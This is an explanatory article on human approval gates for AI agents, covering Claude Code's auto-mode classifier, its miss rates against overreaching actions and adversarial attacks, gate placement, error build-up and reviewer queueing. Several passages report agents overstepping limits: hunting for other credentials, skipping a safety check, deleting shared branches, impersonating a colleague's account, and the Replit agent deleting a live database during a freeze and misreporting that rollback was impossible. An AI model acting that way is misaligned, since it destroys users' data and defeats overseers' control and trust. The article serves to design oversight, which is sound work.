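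On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. That adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it just sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the report finally arrives.

The story shows how useful a number can be. The 5 per cent limit let the vehicle work out when it had to ask for a decision, whereas "avoid delay" would have left it to guess. But the commander never said what to do if nobody answered. Going ahead was sensible with a dying man on board, but a migration can wait, so it would be better to specify whether the agent should proceed or wait if nobody replies.

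Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by the analyst Robert Bunker of which principles of mission command suit machines. They change shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative from "yes and no" to "yes", with qualifications on two. They keep mutual trust at "no" because a machine can't return the confidence a commander may have in it. The story is weak evidence for these revisions, because they wrote it themselves and the vehicle in it does well.

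### When the request is vague

Real agents have done worse with vaguer orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) includes several examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, kept on a programmer's own machine or on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

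Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. A few more words, such as "on my laptop" or the job's number, would have helped in both cases. A backbrief that listed the branches or named the job would also have exposed the problem.

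Some incidents had less to do with wording. The users had made their goals clear enough, but the agents treated limits as obstacles to get around. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Another found that a safety check was blocking a software release, so it retried with an option that skipped the check.

Precise wording makes a large difference in tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 tasks to each of three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches, and an answer key defined what the agent could change in each. When requests named their target, at most 3 per cent led an agent to propose something out of scope. When requests gave a range of ticket numbers instead, 34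 to 63 per cent did, depending on the agent.

The researchers then added one sentence about scope to every request, for example limiting a cleanup to files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and component. The original runs had produced 143 out-of-scope actions, but the agents proposed none in 384 new runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so each one stated exactly the rules that an agent might otherwise break. A real user has to think of the rule first, and could easily leave out "only my own branches" without realizing that the agent can reach other people's.

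### From written limits to enforced ones

An agent may also break a clear rule or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Important limits therefore need enforcement from outside the agent, but many have none. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, with the product's built-in controls. An automatic classifier matched 16.6 per cent of the rules to a control, and human checks suggest that this figure is much too high. A permission rule can block a particular command, file or website, but it can't enforce a ban on saving secrets in shared code, because that depends on what a file contains.

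Claude Code's auto mode tries to enforce limits that depend on meaning. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. In the March 2026 design, Anthropic sorted actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's own settings allow, although auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any command at all.
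2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data elsewhere and switching off logs. Users can add rules and exceptions, and can list the systems they trust. The classifier also judges whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

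To make that judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could wrongly convince it that an action was safe or that the user had already agreed to it. It also doesn't receive the results that the agent's tools return, because these could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

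Without the agent's explanations and tool results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" got the ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. But when Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. When given only the actions, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

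The review has two stages. The classifier first decides quickly whether to allow or block the action, and is told to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and is told to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and returns control to a person, or the program ends if the agent is running unattended.

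### What the check missed

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut wrong refusals from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through roughly five more of the 52 overreaching actions. With only 52 cases, the 17 per cent figure is imprecise, and the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

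In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's earlier consent too broadly. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy up a proposed code change), and the agent then force-pushes, overwriting the code's shared history, which the user never agreed to. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

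Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates in the three products' checkers they tested. On the original requests, Claude Code's checker approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results, so no checker could have known them. Switching to stronger models gave no real improvement. Adding the sentence about scope, which also keeps the agent within its limits, cut the checkers' misses on those 132 actions from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent and reduced wrong refusals.

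Stated limits help most when the user writes them. Under the March design, the classifier receives the user's messages but not the agent's prose, so it may miss a limit that the agent suggests and the user accepts with "yes".

### What changed by August 2026

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans, and by November it was the default in interactive sessions on nearly all the rest. Anthropic had also barred the classifier from ever approving some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own absolute bans.

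The classifier also gets more information than it did in March. Before the agent sends code anywhere, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the system gives the classifier details of what would be lost. Yang and colleagues' results support this change, but only in combination with clear rules. In tests that used the same procedure for several models, adding tool results did not reduce misses on the original requests. Once the requests stated their scope, adding tool results cut misses from 9 to 2 per cent.

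Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The 7 per cent isn't comparable with the 17 per cent, because Apollo designed its attacks to fool the classifier, while the 52 actions came from agents that were trying to help.

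In March, the default rules blocked an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, the defaults now generally allow this for the repository where the agent is working. A team that relied on the old rule would have lost a limit without changing anything itself, so writing down the limits that matter is safer than depending on a product's defaults.

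### Replacing a gate or calling one

For routine work, a check like this can replace a gate. The minor edit from the migration has an expected loss of ten cents. If the check catches 83 per cent of bad edits, less than two cents of that loss remains, too little to justify spending 67 cents of a reviewer's time.

By contrast, a gate on the deletion would still be worth its cost. The check alone would cut the expected loss from $2,000 to $340. Adding a reviewer who catches half of the bad requests would cut it to $170 if the reviewer's misses are independent of the check's, saving another $170 for a $10 review. The reviewer may well catch far fewer than half, as paid testers did when Anthropic compared them with auto mode in August. But the gate would pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only 3 per cent of the bad deletions that the check let through. These figures use a miss rate from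 coding work, so they are only a guide.

Regardless of the numbers, a gate also avoids the classifier's main weakness, which is inferring whether an earlier remark covers the current action. At the gate, the head of operations approves or rejects the specific deletion.

Auto mode can call a person after 20 refusals, but this trigger is a poor substitute for a gate. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, an agent would take about 5,000 of them on average to reach 20, so a session that gets there much sooner probably has something wrong with it. But the trigger misses any harmful action the classifier approves, because it counts only refusals. Retries make such approvals more likely. If an agent tried three versions of a harmful action, and the classifier had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time.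 The real figure may be lower, since the classifier will often refuse all three for the same reason.

A team that wants a person to decide on the four reserved actions therefore has to arrange that separately. Anthropic lets users write "ask" rules, which trigger an approval request even in auto mode, and advises against replacing review of sensitive operations with auto mode. The team must write rules that match every command that could delete the records or switch the service. It should also keep "stop and ask" in the agent's instructions, because auto mode encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the instructions clearly call for them.

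## Placing gates along the workflow

A company can put an approval gate on the plan, between phases, directly before an irreversible action, or on the finished result. The migration, for example, might have separate phases for copying the records, comparing the two databases, switching the live service and clearing up. The reviewer generally sees more at later gates, but a refusal there prevents less.

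| Position | What the reviewer can see | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intended steps, their order and the agent's assumptions | Any harm that is visible in the plan |
| Between phases | The work so far, such as copied tables and row counts | Everything in the later phases |
| The irreversible action | The exact command and the current state of both databases | That action and whatever depends on it |
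| The finished result | The new database and a log of what the agent did | Further use of faulty work |

### Approving the plan

A mistake in the plan is easy to fix before work starts. If the agent plans to delete the old records before comparing the row counts, the reviewer can reverse the order with one sentence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents, to the earliest fault behind each. In 56 of them, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so returning to an earlier saved state would only have repeated it. The count is approximate because an AI model labelled the runs and humans have not yet checked its labels.

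But a plan, like a backbrief, covers only what the agent expects. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a permission prompt may appear after the agent has made its plan, and that a tool's state may stay hidden until a call to it succeeds. A single argument in a command can also have very large consequences. The migration plan might correctly have the agent delete the old records once the row counts match, but ninety minutes later the agent issues the deletion command with the name of the new database, which the person who approved the plan never saw.

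### Approving the irreversible action

A gate directly before the deletion shows the reviewer the command with the real name in it and the current row counts. The agent might still change something after the approval, or reach the deletion by a route that has no gate.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that deals with both problems. When a reviewer approves an action, the system stores a digital fingerprint of exactly what they approved. A separate program, which holds the credential for the action, compares it with the fingerprint of what the agent is about to send. If even a word of the customer email has changed since the approval, the fingerprints differ and the email doesn't go out.

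The program also checks that the agent's route passed through the right gate, which matters when a workflow branches. The migration might have a gate before the deletion on its normal route but none on the route it follows after a failed copy, when the agent deletes damaged tables and starts again.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on artificial plans and on 271,035 recorded cases from code review, translation and writing assistance. The check accepted the sound plans and rejected those with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or an uncovered route. The researchers didn't compare the design with a working approval system, so the tests show only that it is feasible.

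Gates in this position seem to be rare. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for automating tasks across online services. In 4,268 of them, the output of a language model could reach an outside service such as email or a database. Only 167 of those, about 4 per cent, had a detectable human approval step on the way. That figure may be too high, because a template with several routes counted as gated if only one of them had a gate. But many public templates are demonstrations, and companies may add approvals before they use them.

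Designers also disagree about which actions are irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts sending an email in the notify tier, with actions the user can undo. That may be acceptable for a note to a colleague, but not for an email to every customer.

### Reviewing the finished result

A final review covers the whole job, but a failed run can look fine at the end. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

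An agent can also complete its task while causing damage that the score doesn't reflect. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, 75 per cent of them irreversible. AI models made those judgements and disagreed most on this part of the study, so the count is uncertain.

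In the migration, the final reviewer also has nothing to compare the new records with if the agent has already deleted the old ones. The company should therefore review the result before the deletion, which can usually wait a week.

### How errors build up

If an agent gets each action right 99.5 per cent of the time, its chance of getting n actions all right is 0.995ⁿ, which is 78 per cent for 50 actions and 37 per cent for 200. It will therefore make at least one mistake in most 200-action migrations. To complete all 200 actions without a mistake nine times out of ten, it would need to get each action right about 99.95 per cent of the time, or be wrong roughly once in 1,900 actions.

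This calculation assumes that the chance of a first mistake stays the same throughout the job. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption but not an established law.

In practice, errors cluster. In software tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that an agent's next step was wrong 3 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40 per cent after a wrong one. The 37 per cent figure still holds if 99.5 per cent is the success rate after correct actions. But if 99.5 per cent is the average over all actions, and the error rate after a wrong action is again 40 per cent, about 55 per cent of 200-action runs would be free of mistakes and the rest would contain more than two each on average. A team that wants to know how often a run will be free of mistakes should therefore measure how often first mistakes occur.

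It is less clear whether agents get worse as a job goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the share of correct steps fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, although some of the later errors presumably followed from earlier ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 22 per cent of the long tasks. If its failure rate had stayed constant, its results on tasks about a quarter as long would imply 33 per cent. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76 per cent on the shorter tasks to 50.5 per cent on the long ones, while a constant failure rate would imply about 34 per cent. These estimates are rough and can be wrong in either direction.

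Mistakes also tend to start early. Across 88 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median mistake occurred 18 per cent of the way through, which would be around action 36 of the migration. In 68 of all 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven of them. In 32 runs, the log already contained this evidence when the agent made the mistake, so a reviewer at an early phase gate could have found it.

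An agent can still complete a task after an early mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents solved 72 per cent of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer got much less feedback of that kind and solved only 19 per cent. A phase gate is probably most useful where no automatic test would expose the mistake.

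### A model for spacing the checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the schedule of checks that takes the least of the user's time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants followed the same cycle, starting by confirming whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that step onwards.

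The model turns this cycle into an equation. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the job is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × (D + K + R + V(m − 1))

- C is the time to confirm the state after step j.
- P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right, which is the product of their success rates.
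- V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the job if the user checks at the best later points. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.
- The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j that could be the first wrong one. Pₘ is the chance that step m is wrong and all the steps between i and m are right.
- D is the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m, K is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time to redo steps m to j.
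- V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step, because the user has now verified everything before m.

V at any step is the smallest T achievable from that step onward, so a computer can calculate it by starting at the last step and working backwards. The solver leaves out K because the user has to explain every correction no matter when the checks take place.

In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent. Confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Suppose the user has verified step 3 and next spends one unit checking after step 5. In 72 per cent of cases, both steps are right and the job is finished. In 15 per cent, step 4 is wrong. The user then spends one unit inspecting it and two waiting for the agent to redo both steps, and continues from step 3. In the remaining 13 per cent, step 5 is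 the first wrong step. The user then spends two units inspecting both steps and one waiting for the agent to redo step 5, and continues from step 4. The expected total is about 2.4 units. An extra check after step 4 would raise it to about 3, so the user should wait until after step 5.

In Zhou and colleagues' published schedule, a user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. This schedule doesn't quite follow from the equation. With the same numbers, a user at step 2 needs about 3.7 units if they next check after step 3, but only 3.2 if they wait until after step 5. The best schedule for the whole job has two checks, after steps 2 and 5, which still puts a check directly after each of the two least reliable steps.

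For a long job in which the steps are alike and mistakes are rare, a simpler rule follows from the equation. Wider gaps between checks save confirmation time. But when something goes wrong, the user has on average half a gap to inspect and the agent has half a gap to redo. The best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(2 × confirmation time ÷ (error rate × (inspection time + redo time)))

Suppose a check on the migration takes five minutes, and each action takes five seconds to inspect and 30 seconds to redo. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the reviewer should check about every 59 actions. If the reviewer does other work while the agent redoes its steps, the reviewer loses no time to the redo, and the gap between checks grows to about 155 actions.

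### Testing the model with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university. Each participant supervised a simulated agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made its error at the same point both times. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

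The checks saved time mostly when errors came early, cutting it by about 29 per cent. They made little difference to errors in the middle of a task, and added 4.5 per cent to the time when errors came late. Confirmations were also 38 per cent quicker on average, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

The experiment probably overstates the saving. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have none. Extra checks on those runs only take up time. The agent also got only 87.5 to 93 per cent of its steps right. At 99 per cent, the model leaves only the final check in a 16-step task.

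Participants compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. In computer simulations, the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. The results are therefore better evidence for having some intermediate checks than for putting them exactly where the model does.

### Why an irreversible step needs its own gate

The model minimises the user's time and assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, neither of which suits a deletion. In the model, the user also inspects each state only after the agent has produced it. If a team entered a very long redo time for the deletion, the schedule might add a check of the work leading up to it, but the user would still see the deletion command only after it had run. Zhou and colleagues recognise that some errors are irreversible and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future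 work.

Researchers often test agents on the assumption that someone can undo what the agents do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and concluded that work on recovery is often incomplete or limited to environments that researchers can reset. Outside those environments, restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo what it did to other systems.

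Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The account would have kept its new name even if the agent's memory had been restored.

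The model also assumes that the user notices every error at a check. In the study of eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Some failures have no first wrong step to find. According to Rahman and colleagues, about 43 per cent of failed runs went wrong gradually rather than through one decisive mistake.

For these reasons, a deletion needs a gate before it, even if the schedule doesn't recommend one. The reviewer should look at more than the command. If the deletion comes last in the migration and each action is right 99.5 per cent of the time, there is a 63 per cent chance that the agent has already made at least one mistake, though it may have repaired it. After an unrepaired mistake, a command that names the right database could still destroy the only good copy of some records.

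### Three designs for the migration

The company could arrange its gates in the migration in at least three ways. The times below are assumptions. The second design allows ten minutes to review the plan and five to review each of the four serious actions. "Yes" means the reviewer can refuse before the effect occurs.

| | Ask before every action | Review the plan and the four actions | Review at the end |
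|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | 67 minutes (200 × 20 seconds) | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost at $120 an hour | $133 | $60 | $30 |
| Can stop wider access | Yes | Yes | No, only withdraw it |
| Can stop the switch | Yes | Yes | No, only switch back |
| Can stop the deletion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can stop the customer email | Yes | Yes | No |

Asking before every action costs more than twice as much as the second design and stops no additional serious actions. It also covers the other 196 actions, but reviewing minor edits costs more than it saves. The reviewer has an average of 20 seconds per request and has to recognise the deletion among 199 other requests, which approval fatigue makes harder.

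The review at the end takes little time because it leaves out the most important decisions. It can still find mistakes among the reversible actions, so the company could add it to the second design, bringing the total to 45 minutes. The best time for it is after the switch but before the deletion and the email. The reviewer can then compare the two databases while both exist and use the result to decide whether to approve the deletion.

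The plan review is the easiest part of the second design to drop. Gates on the four actions alone would take 20 minutes and could stop the same four effects. The plan review adds ten minutes and mainly prevents rework, such as copying every table again because the agent misunderstood the new format. It is worth the time on an unfamiliar job, but probably not on the twentieth migration of the same kind.

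These figures cover only the reviewer's working time. If requests have to wait for a free reviewer, the job takes longer under any design with gates in the middle.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. His instructions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

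So Lemkin had asked for a gate in the right place, but only in words. The agent could still reach the live database and run the deletion without approval, and it did. It later told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but that is poor evidence of the cause, because an agent can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

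Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their live code.

The separation is probably the most important of these changes. An agent that works on a development copy can delete all of it without affecting customers, so the user doesn't need to approve each deletion there. But the separation doesn't help with a job like the migration, in which the agent has to work on the live database. That kind of job still needs a gate that the software enforces. Lemkin had a working rollback but believed for a while that he didn't, so the company should also test its rollback before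 the job starts.

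## How gates slow the work, and how many one reviewer can serve

Four approval gates, each with a five-minute review, extend a 100-minute migration to 120 minutes if the reviewer starts each review immediately. That is a small delay in exchange for control over the deletion. The delay grows when several agents share a reviewer, because each request may have to wait for the others, and the waiting can take far longer than the reviews.

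### Tempo

Soldiers use "tempo" to mean the speed at which an operation moves from one decision to the next, and they judge it against the enemy's. A brigade that needs six hours to decide and move has a high tempo if its opponent needs twelve, but a low one if its opponent needs three. A company usually has to meet a deadline instead, although its security team may have to keep pace with an attacker. A three-hour migration is fast enough if the new database has to be ready by Monday, but too slow if a sale starts in two hours.

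Central approval lowers tempo because many decisions have to pass through one person. Each request has to go up and wait its turn, and then someone who wasn't there has to understand it and send back a decision. The wait in the queue grows as more units depend on the same commander, however fast the messages travel. Even a single request can take hours, as at Bihac.

### Requests in a queue

Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the wait. The arrival rate, a, is the average number of requests per minute. The service rate, m, is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per minute. Dividing a by m gives the utilisation, u, which is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If requests arrive at random and the reviewer takes them in order, the expected wait before a review starts is

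W = u / (m(1 − u))

In the migration, each review takes five minutes on average, so m is 0.2. Each agent makes four requests per 100 minutes, which keeps the reviewer busy 20 per cent of the time. With two agents, u is 0.4 and each request waits 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.6), or 3.3 minutes. With four agents, u is 0.8 and the wait is 20 minutes. Doubling the reviewer's work makes the wait six times as long, because a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear a backlog.

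With five agents, u reaches 1, meaning that requests arrive on average as fast as the reviewer can handle them. The reviewer can't make up time lost during lulls, so the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

The reviewer in this calculation spends the whole working day on reviews. One who spends half the day in meetings can handle only half as many requests. If agents run round the clock and the reviewer works eight hours in 24, two-thirds of requests arrive outside working hours and wait an average of eight hours for the reviewer to return. Across all requests, that adds an average of 5.3 hours per request before any queue forms.

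### Agents that stop while they wait

The formula assumes that requests keep coming no matter how long the queue is. But an agent that stops at a gate can't send another request until it has an answer. As more agents wait, fewer can send new requests, and the queue can never hold more requests than there are agents.

A better calculation adds one agent at a time. Each agent works for 25 minutes on average between requests. When it sends one, it finds, on average, the queue that the other agents would have formed without it. If L(n) is the average number of requests waiting or under review with n agents, then

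W(n) = 5 × L(n − 1)

L(n) = n × (W(n) + 5) / (25 + W(n) + 5)

A single agent never waits behind another agent's request, and it has a request under review for 5 minutes in every 30, so L(1) is 1/6. With two agents, each request waits 5 × 1/6, or about 0.8 minutes. Repeating the two steps gives the wait for any number of agents.

| Agents | Wait if requests keep coming | Wait if agents stop | Time per migration if agents stop | Migrations per hour if agents stop |
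|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 min | 0.8 min | 123 min | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20 min | 3.2 min | 133 min | 1.8 |
| 5 | No stable length | 5.0 min | 140 min | 2.1 |
| 10 | No stable length | 20.9 min | 204 min | 2.9 |

Five agents are now quite workable. Ten are possible but wasteful, since going from five to ten raises output by 37 per cent and makes each migration take 46 per cent longer. Beyond ten, extra agents add almost nothing but waiting. Each migration needs 20 minutes of the reviewer's time, so one reviewer can handle at most three an hour, however many agents there are.

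The corrected calculation fits a company that runs a fixed number of agents, each of which stops at its gates and starts a new migration when it finishes the last. The simple formula fits better if customers or a timetable start the jobs, because new jobs then arrive whether or not the old ones are stuck. It is also more accurate for agents that work on something else while they wait. The instruction for the migration told the agent to carry on with other parts of the job if nobody answered, so it might send a second request while the first was still in the queue. This keeps the work moving, but the queue can grow longer because waiting for an answer no longer stops the agent from sending new requests.

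The choice of gates matters more than the choice of formula. If the agents asked before every action, each migration would need 67 minutes of review, so one reviewer could handle fewer than one an hour, compared with three an hour when the agents ask about only four actions.

### Uneven reviews and second reviewers

Both calculations assume a particular spread of review times, with many short and a few long. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, which multiplies the simple formula's wait by (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The simple formula is the case where v is 1. If every review took exactly five minutes, v would be zero and four agents would wait 10 minutes instead of 20. If nine reviews in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 32, the average would still be five minutes, but the wait would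 be 42 minutes. If a request arrives without its row counts, the reviewer has to find them, which delays every request behind it.

For the same reason, a tool that speeds up the average review can lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, AI assistance cuts the average human attention per task from 60 minutes to 51, but the check misses some errors, which later become long repair jobs. Tasks wait longer than they did without the tool, unless the team was already busy more than about 76 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this can happen.

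With four agents whose requests keep coming, adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait from 20 minutes to about one. The reviewers should also share a queue. If eight agents are split between two reviewers with separate queues, requests wait 20 minutes on average. With a single queue they wait about nine, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. But both reviewers have to be able to decide every request. If only the head of operations may approve a deletion, a second reviewer can shorten the wait for deletions only by taking over that person's other requests.

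*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For the migration, a limit of 60 per cent utilisation would allow four agents if they stop while they wait for approval, or three if they keep sending requests. A company that adopts such a limit should monitor more than the length of the queue, because the queue also gets shorter when a reviewer approves requests without reading them.

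### When the answer comes too late

The acceptable wait depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents in regulated companies. In this design, every rule that calls for a person also states a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the expected wait is longer than the window, the gate has failed, even though a person is formally in charge. The company then has to add reviewers, make the agent ask earlier, forbid the action, or have the system refuse whenever nobody answers in time.

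The rule matters most when the action will go ahead without an answer, as with a customer email set to send automatically at six o'clock. If the agent asks for approval at ten to six and the reviewer takes 20 minutes, the email will already have gone out. If the agent instead holds the action until someone approves it, there is nothing to undo yet, and a slow answer only delays the work.

In Besanson's worked example, a company's agent places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more goes to a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. If the manager doesn't decide in time, the system refuses the order. Treating silence as consent would let orders through without review when the queue was longest, because that is when the agent is most likely to get no answer.

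A company should set the window by the share of requests that would miss it, because comparing the window with the average wait is too lenient a test. With two agents and the simple formula, the average request waits 3.3 minutes and then takes five to review, which fits within a ten-minute window. But waits and reviews vary, so about 30 per cent of requests would still have no decision after ten minutes. Unless the agents resend expired requests, the true share would be somewhat lower, because those requests leave the queue.

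It should also decide what happens to the rest of the job when a request expires. In Besanson's algorithm, the agent makes a new plan after a refusal, while a timeout ends the run. Ending the run may suit a purchase order, but in the migration it could leave only half the tables copied.

Besanson also suggests telling agents the rules in advance so that they send fewer requests that are bound to fail, and expects this to help an overloaded queue more than extra staff would. But with four agents and one reviewer, adding a second reviewer cuts the wait from 20 minutes to about one, while halving the requests cuts it to 3.3 minutes. Reducing requests is still much cheaper than paying another reviewer.

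A late approval may rest on out-of-date evidence. Customers keep ordering while a deletion request waits, so row counts that matched at noon may not match at 12:20. A fingerprint of the approved command wouldn't reveal this, since the command hasn't changed. *ZeroGate* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up agents under such controls, requires the gate to check the evidence again after the wait and never lets an expired request count as approved. It also warns that always taking the most urgent request first can leave the others waiting indefinitely, and suggests reserving some capacity for older, unclear cases.

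### When refusal by default is dangerous

Refusing by default is safe only if the agent can safely stop and wait. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

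*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on. One stationary car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The filing doesn't separate cars that were waiting for confirmation from cars that had stopped for other reasons, so it doesn't show how much of the trouble the confirmation rule caused.

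Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure", apparently rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports that. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and after the blackout it began revising them to match the size of its fleet. It also began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, in effect replacing some approvals with a better standing rule.

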